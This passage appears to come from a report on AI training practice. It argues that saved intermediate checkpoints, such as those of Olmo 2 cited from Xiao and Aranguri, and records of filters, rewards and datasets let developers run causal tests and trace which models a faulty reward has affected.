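Saved checkpoints make causal tests practical, because the developer can repeat one stage instead of all of training. Xiao and Aranguri chose Olmo 2 for this reason, and say that no other recent, competitive family of open models comes with both the post-training data and the intermediate checkpoints. The developer should also keep rejected examples and record the version of each filter, to check later what the filter removed. With a list of the rewards and datasets used in every run, the developer could find all the models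 that a faulty reward has affected, including any still in training.
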